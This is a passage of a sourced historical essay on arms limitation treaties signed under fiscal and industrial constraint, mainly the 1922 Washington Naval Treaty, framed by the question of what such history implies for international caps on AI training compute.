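# Arms limitation treaties signed under fiscal and material constraint, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to New START, and what they imply for limits on AI computing power

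## What does it mean for a treaty to limit what states could not build anyway?

An arms limitation treaty limits the number, size or type of weapons its parties may hold or build. Between 1922 and 2010 the major naval and nuclear powers signed at least ten of them, covering battleships, cruisers, missile defences, tanks and nuclear warheads. Often one or more of the signatories was short of money, factories or both. One simple explanation is that scarcity makes limits easy to agree on, because a state that cannot build more weapons for now gives up little by promising not to.

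The standard example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. It dealt mainly with battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships of the period, known together as capital ships. The treaty (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With some listed exceptions, no party could lay down a new capital ship until ten years after November 1921, a pause historians call the building holiday. Money was plainly a concern, since the preamble gives as one aim "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had himself designed a plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but when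 the American invitation to the conference arrived he remarked, "There was no chance of building an eight-eight fleet". Costlow (2022), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, concludes more generally that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made.

The present-day case is a cap on the computing power used to train AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, roughly the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the training run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days supply about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute cap would be an agreed limit on that total, or on the chips that supply it. A state that can neither buy nor make more chips already has a practical limit on its training compute,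 although it can raise that limit somewhat by running its chips for longer. This is the basis for the argument that states would give up little by accepting an international cap during a shortage of AI chips.

### Caps, headroom and constraints

A cap is the highest quantity a treaty allows. It binds only when it is lower than what a state would otherwise build. Headroom is the gap between the cap and what the state holds or can build, and a cap with headroom does not yet bind. Headroom can result from fiscal constraints, which are limits on what a government can raise, borrow or persuade its legislature to spend, or from material constraints, which are limits on shipyards, factories, skilled labour, raw materials or components.

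Suppose two states agree to hold no more than ten battleships each for the next ten years. State A has six, and its only large yard can build two more in that time, so it would reach eight with or without the treaty. The cap does not bind A, which would stay two ships below it. State B has ten and has already paid for five more, so it must change its plans and give those five up.

A still gains a good deal from the treaty, because its eight ships now face ten instead of fifteen. A poorer state may therefore want a treaty because it limits the richer one, and not only because the poorer state gives up little. Katō reasoned in much the same way. Costlow reports that he told colleagues that Japan, being far weaker than the British and Americans, would benefit from keeping them "tied down" to a ratio of 10:10:6. The cap could also come to limit A. If A opens a second yard in the fifth year and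 could then reach fourteen ships, the same cap would hold it four ships below that.

Real cases are harder because the analyst has to choose a baseline. The ten capital ships that Japan kept in 1922 came to about 300,000 tons, which left a little room under the cap, but less than one new ship of the maximum permitted size, 35,000 tons. The cap was severe compared with the eight-eight plan, which called for sixteen ships, because it left room for only nine of that size. If Katō was right, the cap may hardly have limited Japan compared with what its treasury could have paid for. Much of the disagreement over whether the treaty achieved anything comes from writers using different baselines.

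### Unable to build, or unwilling to pay

In 1921 the United States had the shipyards and, compared with the other powers, the money to keep building warships, but Congress would not vote the funds. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, President Warren Harding took office with naval ambitions but met opposition to continuing the wartime build-up, both in Congress and across the country, led by Senator William Borah of Idaho. This still counts as a fiscal constraint, since a government cannot spend without its legislature's approval. But a legislature can change its mind in a single session, whereas a state without enough slipways or armour plants needs years to acquire them.

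The distinction mattered in the bargaining because a state that is unwilling to build can still use its spare capacity as a bargaining counter, and a state that is unable to build has to take that capacity into account. Harding could threaten the other powers with a contest he expected to win, and Costlow quotes him as saying "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Given the mood in Congress, the credibility of this threat is open to doubt, but the Japanese naval leadership believed it. It regarded a fleet 70 percent the size of the American one as the minimum. When Katō asked from Washington whether he might accept less, it replied that Japan obviously could not compete with the United States numerically and that a failed conference would bring a fiercer building race.

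Few governments are purely unable or purely unwilling to build. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes Japanese moderates who accepted naval reductions because an arms race would weigh heavily on the economy, a judgement about both what was possible and what was worth the expense. The distinction still helps predict what happens later, because reluctance can vanish after an election or a scare, while a shortage of shipyards or components tends to ease more slowly and visibly, giving the other parties some warning.

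### Three questions in place of one

Calling a cap "easy to accept" may mean that states will readily sign it, that it changes their behaviour little, or that they will keep to it once the scarcity eases. These claims need separate assessment, because one can be true of a treaty when another is not.

How hard it is for a government to accept a cap depends on what it believes it is giving up when it signs. A government that could not have built past the cap anyway gives up less, but it still gives something up. The 1922 treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases in listed Pacific territories of the United States, the British Empire and Japan, a concession that had nothing to do with spare tonnage. A government that gives up few ships may also lose considerable standing at home. Costlow repeats an anecdote about Katō Kanji, a high-ranking Japanese naval officer, who wept on the day his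 government accepted the 60 percent ratio and shouted that war with America began now.

Political scientists call a treaty's effect on behaviour its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If every party would have stayed under the cap anyway, compliance will be perfect and the effect close to nil, so a good compliance record is weak evidence of success. A cap may also change what states build outside the capped class. The Washington treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Japan and Britain shifted their building towards them. The cap on battleships therefore changed what the navies built without a comparable reduction in spending or danger.

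A cap that a state has little wish to exceed may not last if its wishes change, as happened with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece, which they cut to one site in 1974. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the Americans activated their site in North Dakota in October 1975 and shut it within months, because it cost too much for the little protection it gave. After that, the limit on interceptors barely constrained the United States, although the treaty's ban on testing sea-, air- and space-based systems was a more serious restriction. The permitted number had not changed since 1974 when President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave, saying the treaty stood in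 the way of defences against terrorists and "rogue" states.

### What would count as evidence

The evidence for what a state would have built without a treaty includes what it had planned before signing, what its legislature had funded and what its yards or factories could deliver. Plans alone are weak evidence, because a navy may draw up a large one to bargain with or to satisfy its own officers. The eight-eight plan therefore shows rather little by itself about the ships Japan would have launched. Money already voted is better evidence, and a hull on the slipway is better still. Article II of the 1922 treaty covered such hulls, obliging the United States, the British Empire and Japan to dispose of all capital ships, "built or building", beyond those the treaty named. A government that breaks up a half-finished ship gives up something it had the means to start, though not necessarily to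 finish.

A treaty's effect can be judged partly by whether a state then builds up to the cap, stops short of it, or turns to something else. A state that builds to the cap and stops there was probably constrained by it. One that stops well short may have had other reasons, though the treaty can still have contributed. The United States and Britain at times failed to build even what the naval treaties allowed. Costlow attributes this partly to the expectation of further treaties, because Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next agreement might limit or scrap. On that reading, the treaty held both navies below its own cap, which is hard to reconcile with his other conclusion that arms control ratifies choices already made. Both could be true if the treaty confirmed an existing reluctance to build and then prolonged it. In that case, a fleet smaller than the cap allowed does not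 prove that the cap had no effect.

States may also sign arms treaties for reasons other than scarcity. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, identifies three motives: disarmament, which aims to weaken the interests that promote war; stability, which aims to limit weapons that reward attacking first; and advantage, which aims to hold a dangerous rival to less than oneself. The Washington treaty fits both stability and advantage, since its limits on battleships and bases favoured defence in the Pacific and its 10:6 ratio favoured the Americans and British over the Japanese. A rich state might have signed for any of these reasons, so a treaty that follows a recession is not enough to show that scarcity caused it. Better evidence would be a state that refused certain terms while it could build freely and accepted them when it no longer could, or a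 party that left a treaty as its capacity recovered.

### The agreements

Ten agreements make up the record. The date is that of signature.

| Signed | Agreement and parties | What it capped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 1922 | Washington Naval Treaty: United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers; size and guns of individual ships | Japan gave notice in December 1934; in force until 31 December 1936 |
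| 22 April 1930 | London Naval Treaty: the same five, though only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted the new tonnage caps | Total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Expired on 31 December 1936, apart from its rules on submarine warfare |
| 25 March 1936 | Second London Naval Treaty: United States, Britain, France | Size and guns of individual ships, with no cap on total tonnage | The parties suspended it in September and October 1939 |
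| 26 May 1972 | ABM Treaty: United States, Soviet Union | Missile-defence sites and interceptors | The United States withdrew on 13 June 2002 |
| 8 December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: United States, Soviet Union | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, at zero | The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 |
| 19 November 1990 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe: NATO and Warsaw Pact states | Tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | Russia left in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
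| 31 July 1991 | START I: United States, Soviet Union | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 launchers for each side, by the treaty's counting rules | Expired in December 2009 |
| 3 January 1993 | START II: United States, Russia | 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads for each side | Never entered into force; Russia abandoned it in June 2002 |
| 24 May 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty: United States, Russia | 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads for each side by the end of 2012 | New START replaced it in February 2011 |
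| 8 April 2010 | New START: United States, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers for each side | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

Under a treaty's counting rules, a deployed warhead is one ready for use on a missile or bomber, and a deployed launcher is the missile or bomber that carries it.

Some treaty endings reveal more than others. When a party uses the exit clause, which sets when and with what notice a party may leave, we can tell who wanted to leave and when. The Washington treaty was to continue past the end of 1936 unless a party gave notice at least two years before that date. The State Department's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) records that Japan's notice arrived on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline.

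The way a treaty ended is less informative about whether it constrained its parties. The 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, had a fixed term, so no government had to renounce it. Oddly, France and Italy ratified it on 6 November 1936, less than eight weeks before it expired, according to the UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The 1936 treaty was due to last until the end of 1942, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, but it allowed a party at war to suspend its obligations. France did so on 10 September 1939, in a note quoted in a telegram to the State Department (1939), and the United States followed on 2 October. War on that scale would probably have ended a treaty that required real restraint as readily as one that limited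 only what states could not build anyway.

The INF Treaty shows that knowing when a state left a treaty is not enough to explain why it left. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) reports that the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and that the United States left accusing Russia of fielding a forbidden cruise missile. The Defense Department then announced that it would fully pursue ground-launched conventional missiles of its own. It seems that by 2019 the treaty was constraining the United States, which had complied with it, and that both Russia's violation and the American wish to build such missiles were reasons to leave.

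## How short of money and shipyards were the naval powers in 1921?

The capital ship race in 1921 was between the United States, Britain and Japan, because France was still recovering from the war and had no large warship programme under way. *The Road to the Washington Conference*, a book chapter on Japanese naval policy, identifies the British and Japanese economies as the most strained. All three countries went through a post-war recession, but they differed in whether it prevented them from building or only made building unpopular.

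### Japan's eight-eight fleet

The Japanese navy's eight-eight plan dated to 1907, when the government approved a national defence policy that named the United States as the navy's "hypothetical enemy". The historian Sadao Asada describes the Americans at that stage as little more than a "budgetary enemy", a pretext for larger appropriations (in Goldstein and Maurer, eds., *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994). According to the history website Old Tokyo, a reluctant Diet, the Japanese parliament, agreed in 1920 to a plan that would add eight ships by 1927, four of them with 18-inch guns. Costlow notes that all sixteen ships were to be less than eight years old. Keeping to that rule would have meant completing an average of two new capital ships a year for as long as the policy lasted.

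The historian John Maurer, writing in The National Interest, puts Japan's naval budget at just under 85 million yen in 1915 and 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. Wartime inflation accounts for part of the rise, but Maurer still considers the growth extraordinary. Warships Research's *japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022) summarises a Dutch embassy note that gives a slightly higher naval figure of 499 million yen for 1921-22. Another 273 million for the army brought defence to 49 percent of the total budget.

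Friar Musings' *Naval Treaties* (2026), a blog post and so weaker evidence, reports that Japan's vice-minister of finance, Nishihara Hajime, warned the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, about the cost of the fleet. Nishihara estimated that construction alone would take 20 to 30 percent of the national budget, and that maintaining and operating the finished fleet would then take a similar share, so completing the ships would have brought little relief. His estimate is at least consistent with the 1921 budget.

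Even so, the Diet approved the spending. In January 1921 the Christchurch Star's *Japan's Budget* (1921) reported, in a cable from Tokyo, a "wail of protest" at a budget that gave half its total to the army and navy. Both houses passed the budget in March without a division, according to the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921), and attached only a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people found it harder to make a living. The more serious doubts came from inside the government, notably from the minister who had designed the plan.

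In February 1919, Katō Tomosaburō told a Diet budget subcommittee that in any competition with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". He later complained that Japan's wealth had not grown in proportion to its naval spending, and that he was at his wit's end. But *Japan Will Finish*, a newspaper report from Tokyo in January 1921, describes a more defiant reply to a formal question about Senator Borah's proposal to stop building warships. Katō said Japan had to complete the eight-eight fleet whatever the Americans did. He might soon have to bargain, so he had good reason to sound determined. His admissions are stronger evidence, because they undermined his own request for money.

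*Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure* (O'Neil, 2003), a study for the American research organisation CNA, puts national product in 1921 at 59.3 billion dollars for the United States and 5.2 billion for Japan, in 1937 dollars, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Including Korea, Taiwan and Japan's other colonies narrows the ratio to just under 10 to 1. Valuing goods at what they cost locally reduces it to about 5.5 to 1. O'Neil prefers the wider gap for military comparisons, because war depends mainly on manufactures and industrial raw materials, whose prices depend on world trade, and much less on cheap local goods and services.

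| | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national product (billions of 1937 dollars) | 61.5 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
| Japanese national product (billions of 1937 dollars) | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| US defence spending as a share of national product | 5.4% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Japanese defence spending as a share of national product | 6.3% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The shares come from dividing O'Neil's constant-price defence figures by his national product figures. They are approximate, partly because the American spending figures follow the fiscal year, but in 1921 Japan devoted more than twice as large a share of its output to defence as the United States did. O'Neil puts Japanese spending on naval equipment and aircraft that year at 153 million in 1937 dollars, or about 2.9 percent of Japan's national product. The same sum was about a quarter of one percent of American national product.

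Sources disagree on when the slump reached Japan. Maurer writes that the economy contracted by more than 8 percent during 1921. O'Neil's main series, based on later work by the economists Toshiyuki Mizoguchi and Noriyuki Nojima, shows national product growing by about 6 percent in 1921 and falling by about 8 percent in 1922. A second series that O'Neil reproduces, from the economic historian Angus Maddison, shows a fall in 1920, growth in 1921 and no change in 1922. Maurer may have the right figure but the wrong year. If so, a collapse in output cannot have pushed Japan into the conference, because most of it came after the delegates had signed. The fiscal constraint does not depend on the date of the slump, because it came from the navy's share of the budget and a worsening balance of payments. According to Maurer, the payments problem threatened the financial system and led the government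 to seek loans on Wall Street, which left Japan badly placed for a naval race with the United States.

Shipyards seem to have been a less immediate limit than money. The Japanese battleship Mutsu was nearly complete in late 1921, and the naval history website Navy General Board notes that public subscription had paid for part of it. According to Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the battleships Tosa and Kaga were due for completion in 1922, and the battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi were under construction. Japanese yards were therefore handling at least five capital ships at once. It is harder to establish whether they could have kept up a rate of two a year. Friar Musings lists yard capacity, raw materials and industrial throughput among the limits that Japanese planners recognised, but gives no figures.

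Japanese naval leaders disagreed about whether their country's industrial weakness was a reason to accept limits. Katō Kanji, the naval officer who later wept over the treaty, argued that the United States could quickly turn its enormous industrial power into fighting forces once a war began, so it could manage with a modest fleet in peacetime, but Japan needed a large fleet ready beforehand. The navy minister held that no fleet would be adequate without the nation's industrial and commercial strength behind it, and that Japan should be content with one it could support. Both men accepted that Japan was industrially weaker, but the state of the budget favoured the minister's position.

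There are also signs that Japan's plan was shrinking before anyone signed a treaty. Before the conference, Japanese naval leaders considered options ranging from the complete eight-eight fleet, through versions with only six or four battlecruisers, to a freeze at existing strength. Then in November 1921 the government cut the navy's estimate for the following year from 479 million yen to 394 million. The finance minister said this would not affect the eight-eight programme, but the Dutch naval staff disagreed, according to Warships Research. Because the conference opened that same month, the cut may partly reflect hopes of an agreement, so it doesn't cleanly show what Japan would have spent without one.

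### Britain's debts and idle plants

Britain ended the war with the strongest navy in the world and heavy debts. B. J. C. McKercher, in Goldstein and Maurer, explains that the government had paid for the war by raising taxes, borrowing on the American market and forcing the sale of a substantial part of the country's overseas holdings. It then had great difficulty collecting what its allies owed. Interest alone came to around a million pounds a day, according to the Navy General Board. In 1919 the chancellor of the exchequer, Austen Chamberlain, pressed for a cut to 15 capital ships.

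The British government had already tried restraint without a treaty. At the end of the war it cancelled three unfinished sister ships of the battlecruiser Hood, and according to Maurer's chapter, ministers hoped the Americans would slow their own building in return. Lord Grey, the ambassador in Washington, was convinced that modest British naval estimates would have that effect. The Americans kept building, which probably made ministers keener on a formal agreement and less willing to act alone again.

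In 1919, the British cabinet adopted what became known as the Ten Year Rule, which instructed the navy, army and air force to draw up their budget estimates on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. The services still had to provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 18 February 1924). The prime minister confirmed in 1923 that the instruction still applied to the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy (Hansard, 22 March 1923).

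In 1921 the rule's ten years still ran from 1919. The rule gave the Treasury a useful argument against new ships but did not forbid them. It became stronger in 1928, when Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, won agreement that the ten years would restart each day until the government cancelled the rule.

The recession strengthened the Treasury's position. British output fell 9.7 percent in 1921, Maurer writes in The National Interest, a drop not matched until 2020. Newspapers that normally supported the navy turned against it. Lord Rothermere denounced "the folly of the big battleship" in the Sunday Pictorial, and his brother, Lord Northcliffe, wanted the money spent on research into cancer and other diseases. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, offered to make Rothermere First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy. When Rothermere declined, Lloyd George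 appointed Lord Lee, with orders to cut spending and, if necessary, to tell the admirals "to go to hell". He also set up a Committee on National Expenditure under Sir Eric Geddes to find savings across government, and defence was an obvious target.

Even so, ministers did not rule out a race. In December 1920 Lloyd George told colleagues that a decision to compete with the United States would be the biggest since 1914. He feared the Americans might respond by demanding harsh terms for repayment of the war debt, and Admiralty projections showed that the Americans could stay ahead in an all-out contest. Maurer concludes that the government nevertheless decided, reluctantly, to build if another attempt at an agreement failed. In 1921 Britain ordered four capital ships, and ministers were resigned to a total of at least eight and perhaps twelve. Churchill, then in the cabinet, had wanted about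 four a year for four or five years. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* cites a telegram sent during the conference in which Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, told Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, that failure would draw Britain into a global arms race.

The British government sent Admiral Sir John Jellicoe round the world in 1919 to survey the empire's naval needs. He recommended a Pacific fleet of 16 capital ships, which he estimated would cost £14 million a year to operate, about two weeks' interest on the national debt. The estimate excluded new ships and the bases and fuel stores he also wanted, so the full cost would have been much higher. Britain could probably have paid for some of this by raising taxes or borrowing more, but ministers did not want to do either in a slump, when they believed public spending was holding back the recovery.

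Britain was not short of industrial plant in 1921 either. *Warship Building on the Clyde* (Peebles, 1986) found that all the river's warship builders had expanded by 1914, largely because of naval demand. After the war they could not find profitable work for yards and engine shops designed for warships. The Sheffield steel firms that made armour plate, shells and gun forgings were in similar trouble, and *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* describes the city's arms industry as among the businesses that suffered most after the war. Evidence from the next few years also points to surplus capacity. An Admiralty minister admitted that some plant for armour, gun mountings and ordnance would stand idle, and that the government was giving no specific grant to maintain it (Hansard, 26 July 1923). Three years later, a member of Parliament stated that Britain had five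 armour-plate plants and that one of them could supply every cruiser the treaty allowed until 1931 (Hansard, 9 November 1926). The First Lord did not dispute this, and replied that he had taken the necessary steps to preserve the plants and their technical staff.

Five British armour plants survived until 1926, so a lack of armour can hardly have limited Britain's choices in 1921. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval arms manufacture, describes severe bottlenecks in heavy guns and armour plate by 1937, along with shortages of skilled labour. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the navy, warned during the negotiations that if the yards stood idle through a ten-year building holiday, Britain would lose the capacity to build large warships. The later shortages were partly a result of the long gap in orders, and they do not explain why the government signed.

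### The American programme and Congress

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships, six battlecruisers and many smaller ships. The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill by 363 votes to 4, and the Senate passed its own by 71 to 8. Entry into the First World War then delayed the big ships, because the navy needed smaller vessels against German submarines, and most of the sixteen were still unfinished in 1921. At the end of the war the navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, recommended a further twelve battleships and sixteen battlecruisers.

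President Woodrow Wilson had tied the programme to the League of Nations, arguing that a United States outside the League would have to arm itself for a dangerous world. The Senate rejected membership, but not all who opposed it accepted that the country then needed a larger navy. Maurer suggests that Borah, one of the League's fiercest opponents, took up naval reductions partly to prove Wilson wrong.

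In December 1920 Congress failed to authorise further funding for the 1916 programme. According to Navy General Board, Borah then introduced a motion calling on the United States, Britain and Japan to halve their naval construction. On the same day, the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, was defending the programme before a House committee. The resolution that Congress eventually adopted by a large majority called on the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference at which naval spending and building programmes would be "substantially reduced", but it set no fixed percentage. Harding then sent the invitations.

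America's own recession explains little of Congress's refusal to fund the ships. Navy General Board gives a 17 percent fall in gross domestic product over 14 months. In O'Neil's constant-price series, national product fell by only about 3.5 percent between 1920 and 1921, then grew by about 7 percent the next year. Both figures may be right if the larger one includes the sharp fall in prices. Costlow attributes the attitude of Congress to the peace movement, which many members hoped to placate, and to a general belief in balanced budgets. American defence spending fell from 3 percent of national product in 1921 to 1.3 percent in 1922. Keeping it at the 1921 level would have provided ample money to finish the ships.

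American yards could also have done the work. Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the pace of construction depended on funding. He estimates that the three battleships closest to completion, Colorado, Washington and West Virginia, might have been ready within 18 months. After a further year of work, five South Dakota-class battleships and two battlecruisers would probably have been more than half complete. Twelve ships in the programme were roughly comparable to the Hood, then the only British ship of its generation. The British had designed larger ships in reply, but at the end of 1921 these were far behind the American ones.

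Harding did not treat Congress's refusal as final. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, dined with him on 12 October 1921 and recorded in his diary that the president felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built". Lodge did not believe that Japan or Britain would accept the American proposals, and thought a refusal would place the blame on them. Harding told his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, and his navy secretary, Edwin Denby, that the opening offer had to prove the government's honesty to the country, so that Congress would support the administration's plans if any European power turned it down. The offer was thus partly a way to get Congress to pay for the arms race he was ready to enter if the talks failed.

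It is uncertain whether Congress would have paid for the sixteen ships. It had approved them by huge majorities in 1916, and a public failure of the talks that Americans could blame on Britain or Japan might have revived that mood. But the 1916 votes came during a world war, and by 1921 the German fleet, which had frightened Congress most, no longer existed. Harding would also have had to ask for the money from members who had just voted overwhelmingly for reductions. Still, the Japanese and British governments could not count on Congress refusing a second time.

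Maurer argues that after another year without an agreement, American and Japanese ships would have been so much closer to completion that both governments might have lacked the political will to scrap them. In late 1921 Congress could still abandon most of the American programme before paying most of its cost.

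## What did the Washington treaty fix, and how much had scarcity already settled?

The treaty named the capital ships that each of the five powers could keep and capped the total tonnage that each could build to replace them. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States gives both sets of figures, which at first did not match.

| | Cap on capital ships (tons) | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Cap on aircraft carriers (tons) |
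|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 500,650 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 580,450 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 221,170 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 182,800 | 60,000 |

Each navy rated its existing ships by its own method, so the figures in the middle column are only roughly comparable between countries. The American total would rise to 525,850 tons once the United States finished two more battleships and scrapped two old ones. The British total would fall to 558,950 tons once two new ships replaced four old ones.

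Britain, France and Italy all exceeded their tonnage caps, but they did not have to scrap ships immediately to meet them, because Article IV applied only to replacements. During the 1920s, the treaty therefore limited fleets mainly through its lists of named ships. The caps would begin to matter when the navies replaced their ageing ships, which for the three largest fleets meant after November 1931.

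No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The total tonnage caps equalled exactly fifteen ships of the maximum size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. During the ten-year building holiday, Britain could still start its two new ships immediately, France and Italy could lay down new tonnage in 1927, 1929 and 1931, and any power could replace a ship lost by accident. Aircraft carriers could normally be no larger than 27,000 tons, but each power could have two of up to 33,000 tons and, "in order to effect economy", could convert them from ships it would otherwise have had to scrap.

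Short summaries often get these terms wrong. RGS History's *Washington Conference 1921 information sheet* (2015) gives the caps as 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, but those figures come from the opening American offer. The 5:5:3 ratio is calculated from the treaty's tonnages and does not appear in its text. Article XIX froze Pacific fortifications for all three powers, though some accounts describe the freeze as an American and British promise that left Japan free to fortify.

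Under that article, the United States could not add to its bases or coast defences in Guam, the Philippines or the Aleutians, though it could in Hawaii. Britain accepted the same restriction in Hong Kong and its Pacific islands east of the 110th meridian. Singapore lies west of that line, and Britain worked throughout the interwar years to make it the main base for defending its eastern empire. Japan accepted the freeze in Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and four island groups nearer home. In these places the powers could repair and replace worn-out equipment but not build new bases or enlarge their repair facilities.

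Under Article XXIII, the exit clause, the treaty ran until the end of 1936 and then stayed in force until two years after any party gave notice. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they then had to meet in conference within a year. A government that thought its security had changed could ask for a conference to amend the terms, but it could suspend them only if it was at war. The treaty provided for no inspections. Each government promised to tell the others the names, dates and dimensions of its replacement ships.

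### Hughes's opening offer

Hughes, the American secretary of state, had worked out his plan with a small group of advisers and kept it secret. On 12 November 1921, when the other delegates expected a speech of welcome, he named the ships that he wanted each of the three largest navies to give up. The proposal printed with his speech in Foreign Relations of the United States gives these totals:

| | New ships | Older ships | Total tonnage |
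|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not begun. Altogether the three navies would lose 70 ships totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The offer was less drastic than it looked, because older ships made up more than 40 percent of the tonnage and Britain had already scrapped some of the older ships on its list. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* noted that Britain had spent money on its four new ships but had not yet laid them down.

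The United States offered the most. Its 15 new ships accounted for 57 percent of the new tonnage in the proposal. Hughes said his government had already spent more than $330 million on them, and that some were from 60 to more than 80 percent complete.

Few of the naval staffs had expected anything like this. According to Maurer in Goldstein and Maurer, the American navy's General Board had insisted that any agreement let it complete the 1916 programme, and Admiral Beatty had assumed that any American government would have to finish ships already laid down. Maurer thinks a managed build-up was more likely, with the powers agreeing on how many new ships each would add. Hughes rejected that approach in his speech, arguing that one programme always led to another and that there was "only one adequate way out" of the competition, "and that is to end it now." Winston Churchill expressed his enthusiasm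 to the American ambassador, according to The National Interest.

### Seventy percent and the Mutsu

Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the offer in principle, and the negotiators then argued over Japan's share. Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. If Japan had 70 percent of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, too small to attack by this rule. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times the size, which would be enough. Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the Japanese had obtained an American war plan and gathered from such reports that American officers also wanted a superiority of three to two. Both navies therefore believed that the ten percentage points would decide whether an American attack could succeed.

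Hughes avoided discussing what Japan needed. In a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he insisted that his government had not chosen a ratio for Japan but had used existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships. He wrote that this put the ratio of American to Japanese strength nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6.

Hughes's case for limiting Japan to 60 percent of American tonnage depended on counting unfinished ships. The ships Japan would have kept under the offer, together with the newly completed battleship Mutsu, came to about 67 percent of the tonnage the United States would have kept, so Japan was close to 70 percent in ships afloat. Adding every ship on the offer's list of new construction, at its full designed tonnage, lowers Japan's share to about 53 percent. Congress had called for cuts in naval spending, so Hughes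 was bargaining with ships that his own government might never have finished.

The Japanese navy's committee on arms limitation had resolved in July 1921 that Japan "absolutely requires" a ratio of at least 70 percent. Asada reports that Katō ignored the resolution because he wanted a free hand. Prime Minister Hara Kei had sent him to Washington because he thought no one else, including a civilian delegate, could restrain the navy. The naval leadership replied from Tokyo that Japan obviously could not compete with the United States numerically, so Katō had little reason to fear that it would prefer a building race to a lower ratio.

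The navy minister's chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, went behind his back and ordered the telegraph officer to send the Naval General Staff a dissenting message, drafted by a like-minded captain. But the minister had already used a private channel to his vice-minister to win the approval of the government and of Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, the navy's most revered officer. The minister himself decided to accept 60 percent, a decision Asada calls "intuitive" and aimed above all at better relations with the United States.

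Katō still needed something to show at home. On 2 December he told Hughes and Balfour that he personally thought Japan was entitled to 70 percent, and asked them how he could justify less to his own people. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record made in 1936, quotes the unpublished minutes, in which Katō said that the Mutsu had been practically complete for months, had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had just gone into commission. He said he could hardly explain to the Japanese public why such a ship should be scrapped.

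The Mutsu was on Hughes's list of ships to scrap, and Maurer writes that Japan had hurried to finish it to present the conference with an accomplished fact. Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up the older Settsu instead. In return, the United States could finish two battleships of the West Virginia class, and Britain could build two new ones, later named Nelson and Rodney. The tonnage caps rose from 500,000 to 525,000 for the United States and Britain, and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan.

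The bargain could have cost even more if Britain had insisted on completing two of the 48,000-ton battlecruisers the Admiralty had designed. Maurer thinks this might have put considerable pressure on Japan and the United States to match them. Balfour instead gave way to Hughes and agreed that the new ships would not exceed 35,000 tons.

### Bases in exchange for ships

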